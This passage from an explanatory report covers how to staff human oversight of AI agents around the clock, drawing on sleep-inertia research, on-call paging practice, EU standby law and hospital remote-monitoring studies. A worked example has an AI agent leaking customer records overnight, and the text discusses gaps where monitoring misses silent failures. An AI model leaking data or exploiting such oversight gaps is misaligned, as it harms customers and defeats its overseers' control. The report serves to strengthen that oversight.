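3. **Record separate judgements before any discussion.** Software should hide the first reviewer's answer until the second has submitted one. For the riskiest requests, it should also hide the automated monitor's verdict. If the reviewers disagree, the agent should wait while they discuss it.
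4. **Give every alert a named owner.** If an alert appears on two screens, each person may assume that the other is dealing with it. The system should assign it to Ana and pass it to Ben if she doesn't acknowledge it within, say, two minutes. On a shared watch, each person should also have main responsibility for particular displays.
5. **Let either person stop the system.** If both must agree, one inattentive person can block the other's correct decision.
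6. **Give each person their own results.** People loaf more when nobody can identify their contribution. Planted faults can show what each person caught, as well as what the pair caught.

An employer can also use planted faults to estimate the correlation *r*. Suppose Ana and Ben each miss 30 of 100 planted faults. If 15 of the faults they miss are the same, *r* is (0.15 − 0.09) ÷ 0.21, or about 0.29, and Ben catches half of what Ana misses. If 25 are the same, *r* is about 0.76 and Ben catches only five of Ana's 30. In that case, the employer should change how the two work together before paying for the extra staff that a permanent second seat requires.

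## On-call paging and escalation at night

A resting colleague can't serve as a second monitor, but a page can wake them when something goes wrong. An employer that relies on paging needs to know how soon a sleeping person can respond usefully, which is much later than when they answer the phone.

### One page, from alert to action

Suppose Ben is on call for a company whose AI agents handle customer records. At 3 a.m., monitoring software detects an agent sending records to an unfamiliar address.

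| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 3:00 | The software sends a page |
| 3:01 | Ben's phone rings |
| 3:03 | Ben wakes up and presses "acknowledge" |
| 3:08 | He has found his laptop and logged in |
| 3:16 | He has worked out which agent is responsible |
| 3:18 | He cuts off its access and confirms that the copying has stopped |

If the company measures response time by when the page is acknowledged, it will record three minutes, although the agent leaked records for 18 minutes. Ben took eight minutes to wake up and reach a screen (*p* in the earlier procedure for choosing night cover) and another ten to understand the problem and stop it (*r*).

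Great Circle's *How Often Should Your Engineers Be On Call* (2018) uses a stricter definition, in which the clock runs until the engineer is logged in and working on the problem. Ben's time would then be eight minutes, which still excludes the time he spends reading logs while half asleep. Employers should record the time taken by each step, because each has a different remedy. Keeping a laptop and security key beside the bed shortens the login, and an alert that names the agent and links to its off switch shortens the reading.

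People who have just woken can take over from an automated car in time and still drive badly. *Duration of sleep inertia* (Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues, 2023) reviews 70 studies for EASA, including three in which people slept for 15 to 20 minutes in a driving simulator before having to take over. Everyone took control in time, even with a limit of 15 seconds. But they steered poorly for the next three to five minutes, with lane deviations of up to 25 centimetres, compared with 5 centimetres for drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% in the same simulator.

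### How long sleep inertia lasts

Of the 45 studies that measured how long sleep inertia lasts, 36 found that the impairment was gone within 35 minutes of waking. Fischer and colleagues recommend that EASA use 35 minutes as its reference figure. But one of the few studies of people at work found that medical interns responded more slowly for an hour after waking on call. That study tested each intern only once in the morning, so the hour is a rough estimate.

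Almost all of this research used simple laboratory tests, and only two of the 70 studies examined decisions. In one, researchers woke people twice a night to manage a simulated wildfire. Their performance was about 50% below their best for the first three minutes and had mostly recovered after 20, but it was still below their best after 30. In the other, a simulated military exercise, eight of the ten people woken failed the task, and four couldn't cope when the situation suddenly changed. They were also short of sleep and near their circadian low, so sleep inertia was only part of the cause. An overseer paged at 4 a.m. during a bad week would be in much the same state.

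Sleep inertia may impair some kinds of thinking less than others. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* reports that waking people at night didn't make them more susceptible to anchoring, the tendency to base an estimate too closely on the first number they see. In 20 of 21 studies that compared speed with accuracy, sleep inertia affected speed at least as much as accuracy, and people often stayed accurate by slowing down. This is a good reason not to hurry someone who has just woken up, if the system can wait.

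The time of the call also affects sleep inertia. *An endogenous circadian rhythm in sleep inertia results in greatest cognitive impairment* (2008) reports that sleep inertia in 12 adults was worst when they woke during the biological night, although Fischer and colleagues note that it faded within 20 minutes at any hour. Earlier sleep loss also makes it worse. Six of the 12 studies that looked for a link between sleep inertia and deep sleep or sleep stage found one, although many researchers attribute sleep inertia to waking from deep sleep.

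Ben can't reliably tell when he has recovered. In 23 of 30 studies, people's ratings of how alert they felt didn't match their test results. If a colleague phones at 3:10 and asks whether he is awake enough to handle the problem, a "yes" is weak evidence that he is.

### Light, caffeine and exercise

All five studies of caffeine in Fischer and colleagues' review found that it helped, but it takes time to work. When soldiers chewed caffeine gum after being woken at 1 a.m., they responded faster than a placebo group from 12 minutes after waking. When they were woken at 6 a.m., the difference appeared only after 18 minutes. Drinking coffee before a short nap works better, but people on call can't drink it before bed every night in case of a page. Caffeine at 3 a.m. may also keep them awake after the problem is over.

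Light has a smaller effect. In one laboratory study, people who woke from deep sleep to blue-enriched light had fewer lapses and felt less sleepy than those who woke to dim red light, but their typical reactions were no faster. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* (Kovac, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in people's homes where light modestly improved alertness and working memory but worsened performance on a visual task, possibly because the lamp got in the way. Ben should turn on the bedroom light but not point a bright lamp at his face while reading a screen.

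Exercise looks more promising as a way to reduce grogginess after waking than it did a few years ago. In an earlier study, a 30-second sprint on an exercise bike made people feel less sleepy without improving their performance, which could make them overconfident. Beauchamps, Sauvet and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia*, tried five minutes of deep breathing, stretches and squats. Their 42 volunteers stayed up until 4 a.m. and then slept until 7. On a short reaction test soon after waking, those who had exercised responded 49 milliseconds faster than a control group and had about two fewer lapses.

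Each group had only 14 people, and everyone knew which treatment they were getting. The control group also spent the five minutes tapping a space bar, which may be a worse way to wake up than starting work. The routine is free, so it's worth trying if the system is already in a safe state. If the agent is still leaking records, Ben should stop it before he starts the routine.

### Sleeping when a call might come

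Being on call can affect sleep even if the phone never rings. Researchers in Adelaide tested this with 70 healthy young men, who each spent one ordinary night and two on-call nights in a laboratory. Nobody received a call until the end of the eight hours in bed. The experiment had three versions, which varied how likely a call was, how stressful the following task was, and how likely the men were to sleep through the alarm (Sprajcer, Jay and colleagues, 2020, *Are Individuals with Low Trait Anxiety Better Suited to On-Call Work?*).

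Soon's *Does Being On Call Cost You Sleep Even When Nobody Calls?* reports that in the first version, the men had less non-REM sleep (which includes deep sleep) and did worse on tests the next day when a call was possible than when it was certain. Yet they felt more anxious before bed when the call was certain. Uncertainty therefore seems to cause some of the harm, and most on-call work involves it.

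This result compares two kinds of on-call night, so it doesn't show how much worse either is than a night off. Surveys suggest that people sleep less when on call, but they include nights when workers were called. In *The Cost of Inadequate Sleep among On-Call Workers in Australia*, 80% of 211 workers said they regularly slept less than seven hours when on call, compared with 66% on ordinary working days.

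An employer probably can't solve the problem by choosing calm people. Sprajcer and colleagues found that men who were generally more anxious coped with being on call about as well as the others, though the study excluded anyone with severe anxiety. It would be more useful to put people on call on fewer nights, including nights as a backup, since the backup doesn't know whether the phone will ring either.

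### Google's on-call standard

Google has published detailed rules for its site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Search and Gmail running. The table summarises Google's *Being On-Call*. An earlier version appeared in 2015.

| Subject | Google's standard | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response time | Typically 5 minutes for urgent services and 30 for others | A service that must work 99.99% of the time can be down for only 13 minutes a quarter |
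| Incidents | At most two per 12-hour shift | Each takes about six hours, including the follow-up work |
| Time on call | At most 25% of an engineer's time | At least half of it should go to engineering projects |
| Minimum team | Eight people at one site, or six at each of two | Two people are always on call, and each team needs enough engineers |

The limit of two incidents is based on how much work incidents create, not on sleep research. An engineer paged at 1 a.m. and again at 4 a.m. is within the limit but has been woken twice. In Google's *On-Call Rotations with Andrew Widdowson (APW)*, an engineer calls the company's cap on incidents a "fatigue limit", which makes it sound more scientific than it is. Google's expectation that a typical shift will have no incidents protects sleep better.

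Google's later chapter, *On-Call*, keeps the same target and says that reliability should never come at the expense of an engineer's health. Neither chapter reports how well the engineers sleep or how many mistakes they make after waking. The target therefore reflects what one large company considers sustainable.

Hospital interns who are called often at night sleep little and poorly. Fischer and colleagues cite a study in which interns slept about 2.2 hours on average during on-call nights. *On-Call Duty Effects on Sleep-State Physiological Stability in Male Medical Interns* reports that stable sleep, a measure of sleep quality, made up 15.1% of the night for 13 interns on call, compared with 28.1% the night before. Google's engineers, by contrast, typically get a single-digit number of pages a week or slightly more, according to Great Circle. If an AI company's overseers get five pages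 a night, they are in effect working a night shift, and the company should let them sleep during the day.

Too few pages can also be a problem. Google wants every engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter, because people who rarely deal with problems lose confidence or become overconfident. It also runs practice exercises. An overseer whose agents almost never fail needs such exercises even more, and should do them in the daytime.

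### An escalation chain

If the first person doesn't answer, the system should page someone else. Suppose Ben has five minutes to answer a page before it goes to Chloe, who also has five minutes. If each answers 90% of pages in time and their failures are independent, the chance that neither has answered after ten minutes is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

Now suppose there is also a 2% chance that a phone outage prevents both from receiving the page. The chance that nobody answers is

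0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0298,

or about 3%, three times as high. In the formula for two monitors, this corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.15 between Ben's and Chloe's failures. During the outage itself, of course, every page goes unanswered.

Adding Dan as a third level on the same phone network only reduces the total to 2.1%, because the outage blocks his page too. The company would do better to give Ben and Chloe a second way to receive pages, such as an app that works over home broadband. Google can send pages to several devices by email, text message, automated call and app. The channels need to work independently, since a text message and an automated call may depend on the same mobile network.

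If the paging software runs on the same servers as the agents, one fault could disable both. A separate service should therefore check for a signal from the monitoring software every minute and raise the alarm itself if the signals stop.

An acknowledgement also shouldn't end the escalation. Someone can acknowledge a page and fall asleep again, and if the escalation has stopped, nobody else is paged. If this happens after one acknowledgement in 20, about 5% of pages are acknowledged but not acted on, compared with the 1% that nobody acknowledges. The system should page Chloe if Ben hasn't logged in within, say, ten minutes of acknowledging.

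The company could also page Ben and Chloe together. If they miss pages independently of each other, the share of pages still unanswered would fall to 1% after five minutes instead of ten. But every page would wake two people, so this makes sense only for rare and very serious alerts.

If Chloe acknowledges the page at 3:10 and takes as long as Ben did to stop the agent, it stops at 3:25. If the decision needs a clear head, she should wait until 3:45 for sleep inertia to pass, and she may then need another ten minutes to read the logs. The safe state must therefore last at least 25 minutes for a simple stop and about an hour for a difficult decision. If nobody answers, the system should stay in its safe state until someone does.

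### Pausing first and paging second

In the example, the agent kept leaking records for 18 minutes because the software waited for Ben to stop it. The software should have paused the agent at 3:00, when it sent the page. False alarms would then interrupt some harmless work, but for most agents that does little harm. Automatic pausing is harder to justify for a robotaxi, which may block a street when it stops.

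An alert should wake someone only when serious harm could happen before morning and a person could prevent it. Reliably pausing the agent often removes the need to wake anyone. If the paused agent can't do more harm and its work can wait until 9 a.m., the software should page Ben only if the pause fails. Google likewise requires every page to call for action, and groups related alerts so that one incident doesn't produce a stream of them.

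Recurring alerts need a permanent fix. Google warns that when an alert fires for the fourth time in a week and an outside system caused the first three, engineers are tempted to assume that the same system caused the fourth. The temptation is probably stronger at 3 a.m., when that assumption lets an engineer go back to bed.

Kovac and colleagues suggest banning all work for 30 minutes after waking, but they acknowledge that emergency services often can't wait that long. They suggest that these services delay only non-urgent calls. They also recommend using checklists and asking a colleague to double-check critical steps. Ambulance staff told researchers that sleep inertia had led them to send the wrong team to an incident, an error that a second person might have caught.

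An AI company can divide the work differently, because stopping an agent is usually much safer than restarting it. For the first 35 minutes, Ben could follow a written checklist that lets him keep an agent paused, cut off its access or call for help. He would need the agreement of someone already awake to restart it sooner or approve anything irreversible, and the agent would stay paused if nobody else was awake.

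### The next day

Suppose Ben finishes at 4:30 a.m. and gets back to sleep at 5:15. If he starts work at 9 as usual, he will have had only six hours of broken sleep, and he may have to approve the actions that agents held overnight.

It isn't clear how long people need to recover. The 13 interns' stable sleep was close to normal on each of the two nights after they had been on call. OrthoBuzz's *A Good Nights Sleep Not While on Call* (2025) discusses a study in which senior surgeons still had reduced heart rate variability, a rough indicator of physical recovery, on the first night after being on call. Both studies were small, and neither shows when a person is fit to make decisions again.

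Some cautious rules are cheap enough to adopt without better evidence:

- After any call between midnight and 6 a.m., the person starts late enough to get a full night's sleep in total. Ben might start at noon.
- A named colleague takes over their reviews until then. The employer should arrange this in advance, because Ben won't want to negotiate a swap at 4:30 a.m.
- Someone else is on call the following night. This is a weakness of week-long on-call shifts, in which one bad night can follow another.

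Google compensates its engineers for out-of-hours work with time off or money, up to a cap that also limits how much on-call work anyone takes on. Time off reduces fatigue only if people take it soon, so a day off next month doesn't replace a late start the morning after a night page.

### When European law counts standby as work

In the European Union, standby counts as either working time or rest. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 35/21* (2021), the whole standby period is working time if the employer's demands "very significantly" limit what people can do with their free time. Otherwise, only the time spent on actual work counts. If people have to wait at a workplace that isn't their home, the whole period counts automatically.

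The response deadline matters a great deal in deciding whether standby counts as working time. Mondaq's *When Is Stand-by Time At Home Considered As Working Time?* (2021) describes a ruling that standby was working time for a firefighter who had to stay at home and be able to reach work within eight minutes. In two cases from 2021, a German firefighter had 20 minutes to reach the city boundary and a Slovenian television technician had an hour to return to a mountain transmitter. The EU court left both decisions to national judges, who must also consider how often calls come and what equipment the employer provides. Mercer's *EU court clarifies standby time under working time directive* describes a ruling later that year, which found no major constraints on a firefighter who could take other work and go where he liked while on standby.

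An overseer with a laptop doesn't have to travel to work, so these cases don't settle whether their standby counts as working time. If they have 30 minutes to respond, they can go out to dinner, and their standby probably counts as rest unless calls are frequent. If they have five minutes, Great Circle points out, they can barely leave home or the office, so a court could reasonably treat that standby as working time.

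If standby counts as working time, a common schedule could be illegal in the EU. Suppose an engineer works three 40-hour weeks and is then on call around the clock for a week, as in Google's eight-person team. If all the standby counts, the fourth week has 168 working hours and the average is 72 hours a week, while EU law generally allows an average of 48. Employers may pay less for waiting than for working, even when both count as working time. Even if standby legally counts as rest, employers are not allowed to schedule so much of it that it endangers people's health.

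### What on-call cover can't do

Some AI oversight tasks need a person who is already awake:

- **Noticing silent problems.** If neither the agent nor a monitor raises an alarm, nobody wakes up.
- **Stopping harm within a few minutes.** Even a well-run chain may need 25 minutes when the first person doesn't answer.
- **Making difficult decisions soon after an alert.** Someone who has just woken up shouldn't decide whether strange behaviour is an attack or a bug, or whether a repaired agent is safe to restart.
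- **Answering requests all night.** A few calls are enough to ruin a person's sleep, and an agent that asks permission every hour needs an overseer on a proper night shift.

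## Overnight monitoring of hospital patients from a central room

Many hospitals employ people to watch patients through the night from a central room, sometimes in another building, because on-call staff can't help a patient whose heart rhythm turns dangerous at 4 a.m. unless someone awake notices. Anyone planning an oversight room can learn from these hospitals, because they record what happens to their patients and researchers can check whether the monitoring helped.

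### Heart-rhythm technicians and tele-ICU teams

In central telemetry, patients on ordinary wards wear portable monitors that transmit their heart rhythms to screens in a central room. A technician there watches dozens of patients and phones the ward when something looks wrong, because only the ward staff can treat the patient. *Use of Monitor Watchers in Hospitals* (2016) describes a national survey with 413 respondents. *What Happened on Telemetry?* (Sandau and Funk, 2019) reports that 61% of respondents worked at hospitals with dedicated monitor watchers, and 62% of those said the watchers sat away from the ward.

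A tele-ICU serves intensive care units (ICUs), where patients are sicker. Nurses and doctors in the central room monitor patients using cameras, vital signs and medical records, and discuss treatment with the bedside staff. Emory's clinicians in Perth did this work. Some tele-ICU teams can order treatment themselves, while others only give advice.

### How many patients one technician can watch

*Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (Segall, Hobbs and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial in which 42 technicians and nurses watched 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours in a laboratory. The screens showed real recordings plus one simulated patient, who at some point went into ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Participants also had to document events and report them by phone, as they would at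 work.

The more patients people watched, the longer they took to report the emergency. Those watching 48 patients missed the 20-second target significantly more often than any other group.

Sandau and Funk cite the trial as evidence of significant delays above 40 patients. Forty is a sensible rough ceiling, but the trial had only about eight people per group and one such emergency each, so it can't show whether 40 is much worse than 32. Its sessions also lasted four hours, only a third of the 12-hour shift that monitor technicians work, according to Virginia Tech Carilion. A limit based on this trial may therefore be too high for the end of a night shift.

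A newer simulation suggests that technicians can struggle even below that ceiling. In *Virtual Monitoring Technician Performance in High-Fidelity Simulations of Remote Patient Monitoring* (Sanghavi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), 12 technicians watched 36 patients for an hour and responded correctly only 52% of the time. Their sensitivity, *d′*, was about 0.48, where zero means guessing, and they tended to be reluctant to report a problem. Their performance didn't change significantly during the hour, so the vigilance decrement doesn't explain the low score.

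The type of alert made a large difference.

| Alert | How it appeared | Average time to notice it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent | Sound and screen | 9 seconds |
| Warning | Sound and screen | 35 seconds |
| Medium | Sound and screen | 39 seconds |
| Advisory | Screen only | 13 minutes |

The technicians responded far more slowly to silent alerts, which required continuous watching, than to audible ones, which they could handle as a queue of requests. Sound may not explain the whole difference, since people also give priority to alerts marked as urgent. But an alert that someone must answer within minutes should make a noise, and an employer should consider removing any alert that doesn't warrant one.

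### Cleveland Clinic's central unit

In 2014, Cleveland Clinic opened a central room away from its wards, where technicians monitored patients at four hospitals around the clock. The clinic also required doctors to choose a reason from a standard list before putting a patient on a heart monitor. *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives*, from Cleveland Clinic, gives results for the first 13 months, which the clinic's researchers published in 2016.

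| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Patients monitored | 99,048 |
| Notifications to wards | 410,534 |
| Patients for whom someone called the emergency team | 3,243 |
| Of these, patients whose heart rate or rhythm changed in the hour before | 979 |
| Of those changes, the number the room detected and reported accurately | 772 (79%) |

The rate of accurate detection for these changes later rose to 84%, which is a good record, but the changes preceded only 30% of the emergencies because a heart monitor can't show every way a patient gets worse. The room therefore gave accurate notice in about 24% of all emergencies. Similarly, an overseer who watches an AI agent's spending and error rate would see nothing unusual if the agent sent a file to the wrong person.

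The technicians could also bypass the ward and call the emergency team directly. They did this for 105 patients, or about eight a month. Of these patients, 27 later had a cardiac arrest, and the team resuscitated 25 of them. Early treatment may have prevented arrests in some of the other 78, so those calls weren't necessarily false alarms. Because the technicians called so rarely, the emergency team had good reason to take every call seriously.

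Cleveland Clinic's comparison of its 93% resuscitation rate with a national survival rate of about 24% is misleading. According to *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring*, the 93% refers to patients whose hearts started beating again, some of whom may have died later. The emergency team also had advance warning in all these cases, which teams don't get for many cardiac arrests in hospitals.

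The number of arrests hardly changed, from 126 in the 13 months before the unit opened to 122 in the 13 months after, while the hospitals monitored 15.5% fewer low-risk patients each week. The study's best-supported finding is that doctors could take these patients off monitors without an obvious rise in arrests. It doesn't show that the central room saved lives, because the hospitals introduced the room and the new list at the same time and there was no control group. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiologist who wasn't involved, told Reuters (2016) that proving a benefit would require randomly assigning patients to on-site or off-site monitoring.

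### Alarms that need no action

Cleveland Clinic estimates that less than 10% of heart-monitor alerts are immediately relevant to a patient's care. About 42% of the central room's notifications, roughly 172,000 in 13 months, resulted from equipment problems such as a failed lead or a lost signal. Someone has to fix these problems, since a patient with a loose lead has no heart monitoring, but reporting them doesn't require a technician with emergency training.

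AAMI's *Alarms Research*, from a US medical technology association, summarises a study that found an average of 96 alarms per patient per day. The median was only 34, so a minority of patients produced a large share of the alarms. Researchers checked the alarms of 30 patients and found that only 34% of critical alarms, the most urgent category, which includes alarms for lethal rhythms, were true, compared with 63% of high-priority alarms.

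If one technician watched 40 patients with the average number of alarms, an alarm would go off about every 23 seconds. Giving each technician fewer patients helps, and so does changing the alarm settings. The researchers calculated that raising the upper heart-rate limit from 120 to 130 beats per minute would remove more than half of the heart-rate alarms. They used past records, so someone would still need to check that patients with heart rates between the two limits stayed safe.

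Choosing whom to monitor also matters. *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* (Cantillon, Burkle and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which monitoring changed treatment for 0.2% of low-risk patients with chest pain but produced an average of 4.7 alarms an hour. The paper's own analysis covers 72,199 monitoring orders at Cleveland Clinic. Emergency calls followed 6.9% of orders for patients with blood clots in the legs or lungs, but only 1.3% of orders after heart surgery, which made up a fifth of all orders.

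Nurses on specialised heart wards handle many problems without calling the emergency team, so Cantillon and colleagues warn against treating a low number of calls as evidence that heart surgery patients need monitors least. A hospital short of monitors could make this mistake, and so could an AI company that ranks its agents by how often staff escalate a problem, since a skilled team may fix its agent's failures without telling anyone.

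### When nobody answers the phone

Sandau and Funk describe a 78-year-old woman whose heart a technician was monitoring from another part of the hospital. The technician saw her heart rate slowing and phoned the ward. Her nurse was busy with another patient, so someone put the technician on hold. While he waited, her heart slowed further and then stopped. He called back, got no answer, and wondered whether the staff were already treating her or the reading was wrong. Her nurse found her without a pulse, and about 20 minutes of resuscitation did not revive her.

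The technician was awake, noticed the problem, and called several minutes before the resuscitation began. Nobody can know whether a faster response would have saved her. Hiring a second technician or shortening his watch wouldn't have fixed the problem with the phone call, because he needed another number to call and a rule for when to call it.

For *Cardiac Arrhythmia Simulations for Comparing Remote Telemetry Monitoring Systems* (2018), researchers staged unannounced cardiac arrests at two hospitals. Staff responded faster at the hospital where monitor watchers could reach the patient's nurse more directly. The hospitals differed in other ways, so the phone system may not explain the whole gap.

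Staff in Cleveland Clinic's central room had an up-to-date list of which nurse was caring for each patient, the nurses' direct mobile numbers, and a separate crisis phone. People overseeing AI agents need the same information about whoever can stop each agent. Their screen should also show when someone has started to deal with a problem, so that they don't have to guess as the technician did.

### Conflicting results from tele-ICUs

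Studies of tele-ICUs have been larger than those of central telemetry, but their results conflict. *Telemedicine with clinical decision support for critical care* reviews two favourable studies by Craig Lilly and colleagues. HealthExec's *VA ICU telemedicine intervention has no impact on mortality, length of stay* describes a less favourable one from eight US veterans' hospitals. The first large randomised trial, TELESCOPE, came later and involved 30 Brazilian ICUs. Pereira, Noritomi and colleagues (2024) reported it in *Effect of Tele-ICU on Clinical Outcomes of Critically Ill Patients*.

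| Study | What the remote team did | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lilly, 2011 | Monitored patients and checked their routine care | Earlier patients | 11.8% died in hospital, against 13.6% before |
| Lilly, 2014 | Monitored patients, with full authority over treatment | Control group | 10% died in hospital, against 11% |
| Veterans' hospitals | Monitored patients | Earlier patients, and ICUs without the service | No effect on deaths or length of stay |
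| TELESCOPE, 2024 | Held weekday rounds with local staff | ICUs assigned at random | 41.6% died in hospital, against 40.2%; not a significant difference |

TELESCOPE did not test night cover. A remote specialist discussed each patient with the local team from Monday to Friday and met ICU managers once a month to review performance, but nobody in a central room monitored the patients between rounds. The other three studies are more relevant to an overnight room, but they count deaths over whole hospital stays, so they can't separate the effect of the night staff from what happened during the day.

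*Implementation of Remote Patient Monitoring and Earlier CERT Activation* compares night and daytime cases separately, before and after a hospital introduced remote monitoring on its wards and began calling its emergency team earlier. Among survivors, the median hospital stay fell from 11.8 to 10.0 days for night cases and from 11.9 to 11.1 days for daytime cases. Only the fall at night was statistically significant. Remote monitoring could well help most when fewer people are on the ward, but a significant result at night and a non-significant one during the day don't prove that the effects differ. The earlier emergency calls may also explain some of the improvement.

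*The Case for Telemedicine-Enhanced Nighttime Staffing in a Neuro-ICU* covers 3,073 patients at a hospital that replaced on-site overnight specialists with remote ones. The change required four fewer doctors but two more nurse practitioners. Afterwards, staff used the mobile video unit a median of 10.5 times a month, or about once every three nights. At that rate, the remote specialist is closer to being on call than to monitoring patients continuously. The bedside team may have been able to handle most problems itself, or it may have hesitated to ask for help.

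### Why the tele-ICU results differ

Study design is part of the explanation. Hospitals change in many ways over a few years, and a comparison with earlier patients attributes the effects of all those changes to the tele-ICU. The veterans' hospital study controlled for this by also following ICUs that never adopted the service, and it found no benefit.

Differences between patients are another problem. In Lilly's 2011 study, the odds of death in hospital were about 15% lower after the tele-ICU opened, but 60% lower once the researchers adjusted for how the patients differed. Most of the estimated benefit comes from this adjustment, whose reliability depends on how accurately the hospital recorded how ill each patient was.

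The same caution applies to more recent work. *Effectiveness and Cost Analysis of Implementation of Tele-ICU* links a tele-ICU to fewer deaths, fewer complications and lower costs among 26,684 patients in three Japanese units. Its method accounts for existing trends, but not for other changes that coincided with the tele-ICU's introduction. In *Impact of Tele-Intensive Care Units on the Clinical Outcomes*, Brazilian patients with COVID-19 were less likely to die in intensive care if remote rounds covered more of their days there. But patients who died soon after arriving may not have had time to receive even one round.

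The studies also tested different services, so design can't be the only reason. The remote teams' **authority to act** varied a great deal. *Do Not Give Up Your Stethoscopes Yet* reports that the team in Lilly's 2014 study had complete autonomy over patients' care, whereas earlier programmes mostly offered advice. TELESCOPE's specialists could only advise. Critical Care Reviews, which summarises intensive-care research, cites a 2021 meta-analysis that linked decision-making authority to fewer deaths and shorter stays. That fits what happened to the technician on hold. However, hospitals that give a remote team full authority may also be better organised in other ways.

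**Cooperation from bedside staff** matters when the remote team can only advise. In TELESCOPE, local staff accepted 74% of the remote specialists' 151,723 recommendations, and rounds took place on 68% of the days when they should have. Both figures could be higher, but a service that could save many lives should have shown some benefit at those levels. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether staff carried out the advice, or whether the recommendations they rejected included the most important ones.

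Gaps in local staffing can increase or limit the benefit of remote support. Pereira and colleagues chose ICUs without regular rounds led by an intensive-care specialist, which seemed to have the most to gain. But Adriano Pereira says in ISGlobal's *Large Clinical Trial Calls into Question a Physician-Based Telemedicine Model* (2024) that some may not have had enough staff or equipment to benefit. Remote advice has little effect if bedside staff don't have time to follow it. The pandemic also began during the trial, and almost three-quarters of the patients arrived after that.

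The benefit in Lilly's 2011 study may have come from better routine care rather than from watching patients. The remote team checked whether patients were getting recommended care, and the share who received treatment to prevent blood clots rose from 85% to 99%. A day-shift nurse with a checklist might achieve the same. Better routine care doesn't always improve outcomes, though. In ERIC, a German trial, a remote programme improved adherence to quality standards, but *Telemedicine in adult intensive care* reports no evidence that it shortened ICU stays or reduced deaths within 180 days.

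Results also vary among hospitals with similar services. *Policy Considerations for National Virtual Hospitals* describes a study of more than 500 American hospitals in which tele-ICUs were linked to fewer deaths overall, but the reduction was statistically significant at fewer than half of the hospitals that adopted them.

A second Brazilian trial, TELESCOPE 2, adds remote nurses, physiotherapists and pharmacists to the specialist's rounds, along with help for managers. It planned to include patients at 25 ICUs between January 2024 and January 2026. *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial* (dos Santos, Chaves and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers will analyse the data but gives no results. The trial should show whether the first one failed because it relied too heavily on one doctor. But it also tests daily rounds, so it won't show whether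 monitoring patients overnight saves lives.

### Filtering alarms with AI

Hospitals are starting to combine central rooms with AI. The American Hospital Association (2026) reports that many are beginning to adopt central monitoring, and that UCHealth, a hospital group in Colorado, uses AI with remote monitoring to tackle sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. This adoption does not show that the technology makes patients safer.

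*Implantable cardiac monitors* evaluates AI software that screens recordings from heart monitors implanted in patients living at home. The software still detected the abnormal rhythms, and the time staff needed to review recordings from 100 patients fell from 23 minutes a day to 13. But these recordings can often wait for a reviewer, whereas an alarm filter on a ward would have seconds to decide whether a patient's heart had stopped.

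A strict threshold can also reduce the number of alerts. *Impact of Emergent Physician Notifications from Mobile Cardiac Outpatient Telemetry* studied patients who wore monitors at home. One of the triggers for an emergency notification was a heart pause of at least ten seconds. The researchers chose such a long pause so that most notifications would need action, and 85% led to unscheduled contact with a doctor or other provider. They acknowledge that most providers would probably want to hear about shorter pauses. A high share of useful alerts can therefore mean that the filter is accurate or that it discards too much. An employer has to check a sample of the discarded events to find out which.

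### What other oversight rooms can use

An AI company can copy three of the hospitals' methods:

- **Set a load limit, and test it.** Start well below the number at which people first struggle, and plant a serious fault late in the night to see how long the overseer takes to report it. Count alerts as well as agents, because one noisy agent can take up as much attention as ten quiet ones.
- **Provide a direct line to someone who can act.** If overseers can stop an agent themselves, they don't need to phone anyone first. If they can't, give them a second contact and let them bypass the first after a fixed time.
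- **Audit the alarms every month.** For each type, record how many were true and how many led to action. Then change the threshold, send equipment faults to someone else, or stop monitoring systems that rarely need it.

Suppose one overseer covers 40 agents, each of which raises four alerts an hour, about the same rate as for the average hospital patient. If each alert takes 20 seconds, the overseer spends 53 minutes of every hour on alerts and has almost no time to look for silent problems. An audit that safely removes half of the alerts would reduce this to 27 minutes. Giving half of the agents to a second overseer would cut each person's workload equally but cost another salary every night.

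The figure of forty patients per technician is no guide to how many AI agents one person can oversee. A technician looks for a few dangerous rhythms that doctors have understood for decades, while an agent can fail in ways that nobody has seen before. The 20-second target doesn't apply to agents either, because software can often pause an agent as soon as an alarm sounds, which gives the overseer minutes instead of seconds to respond.

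Hospitals also have a nurse near the patient, who can check whether an alarm is real and may discover a problem that the central room missed. An agent working at 4 a.m. may have nobody to make these checks. The company may learn of a missed fault only when a customer complains, or never, so it can't judge its night staff by counting known incidents. It has to review some of the agents' overnight work in the morning, including work that raised no alarm.

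## Calculating how many people a post needs

Adding one round-the-clock overseer post means hiring at least five people, because people take days off and holidays and get sick. The **relief factor** is the number of employees needed to keep one post filled.

### The relief factor

A post that never closes needs 24 × 7 = 168 hours of work a week. Suppose each employee has a 40-hour contract and is available for 80% of that time. Each then supplies 32 hours a week, so the relief factor is 168 ÷ 32 = 5.25.

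A full-time year has about 260 working days, so 80% availability means 52 days away. That could be 25 days of holiday, ten public holidays, eight days of illness and nine of training. APCO International's *Determine Net Available Work Hours (NAWH)* subtracts the same kinds of absence for emergency dispatch centres. Employers should use their own records, preferably covering about three years, as Lexipol advises US jails to do. Because leave varies by country, Soon's *How many people does one 24/7 post need?* gives relief factors from 4.47 in the United States to 6.15 in France, before allowing for breaks.

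If each person takes a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes on screen, they spend only 75 of every 85 minutes on the post. Their 32 hours a week become about 28.2, and the relief factor rises to 5.95, so two seats need about 11.9 people.

These figures assume that nobody works overtime, that meal breaks are unpaid, and that all other paid time goes to the post. They also assume that someone is available to take over for each ten-minute break. At night, a post with a single seat often has no such person, so the employer needs a colleague in the building who can interrupt other work, or a system that can pause. Keeping a second person on duty just to cover breaks raises the total to 10.5 employees. The earlier rotation, in which three people shared two live displays, needs 3 × 5.25 = 15.75 employees.

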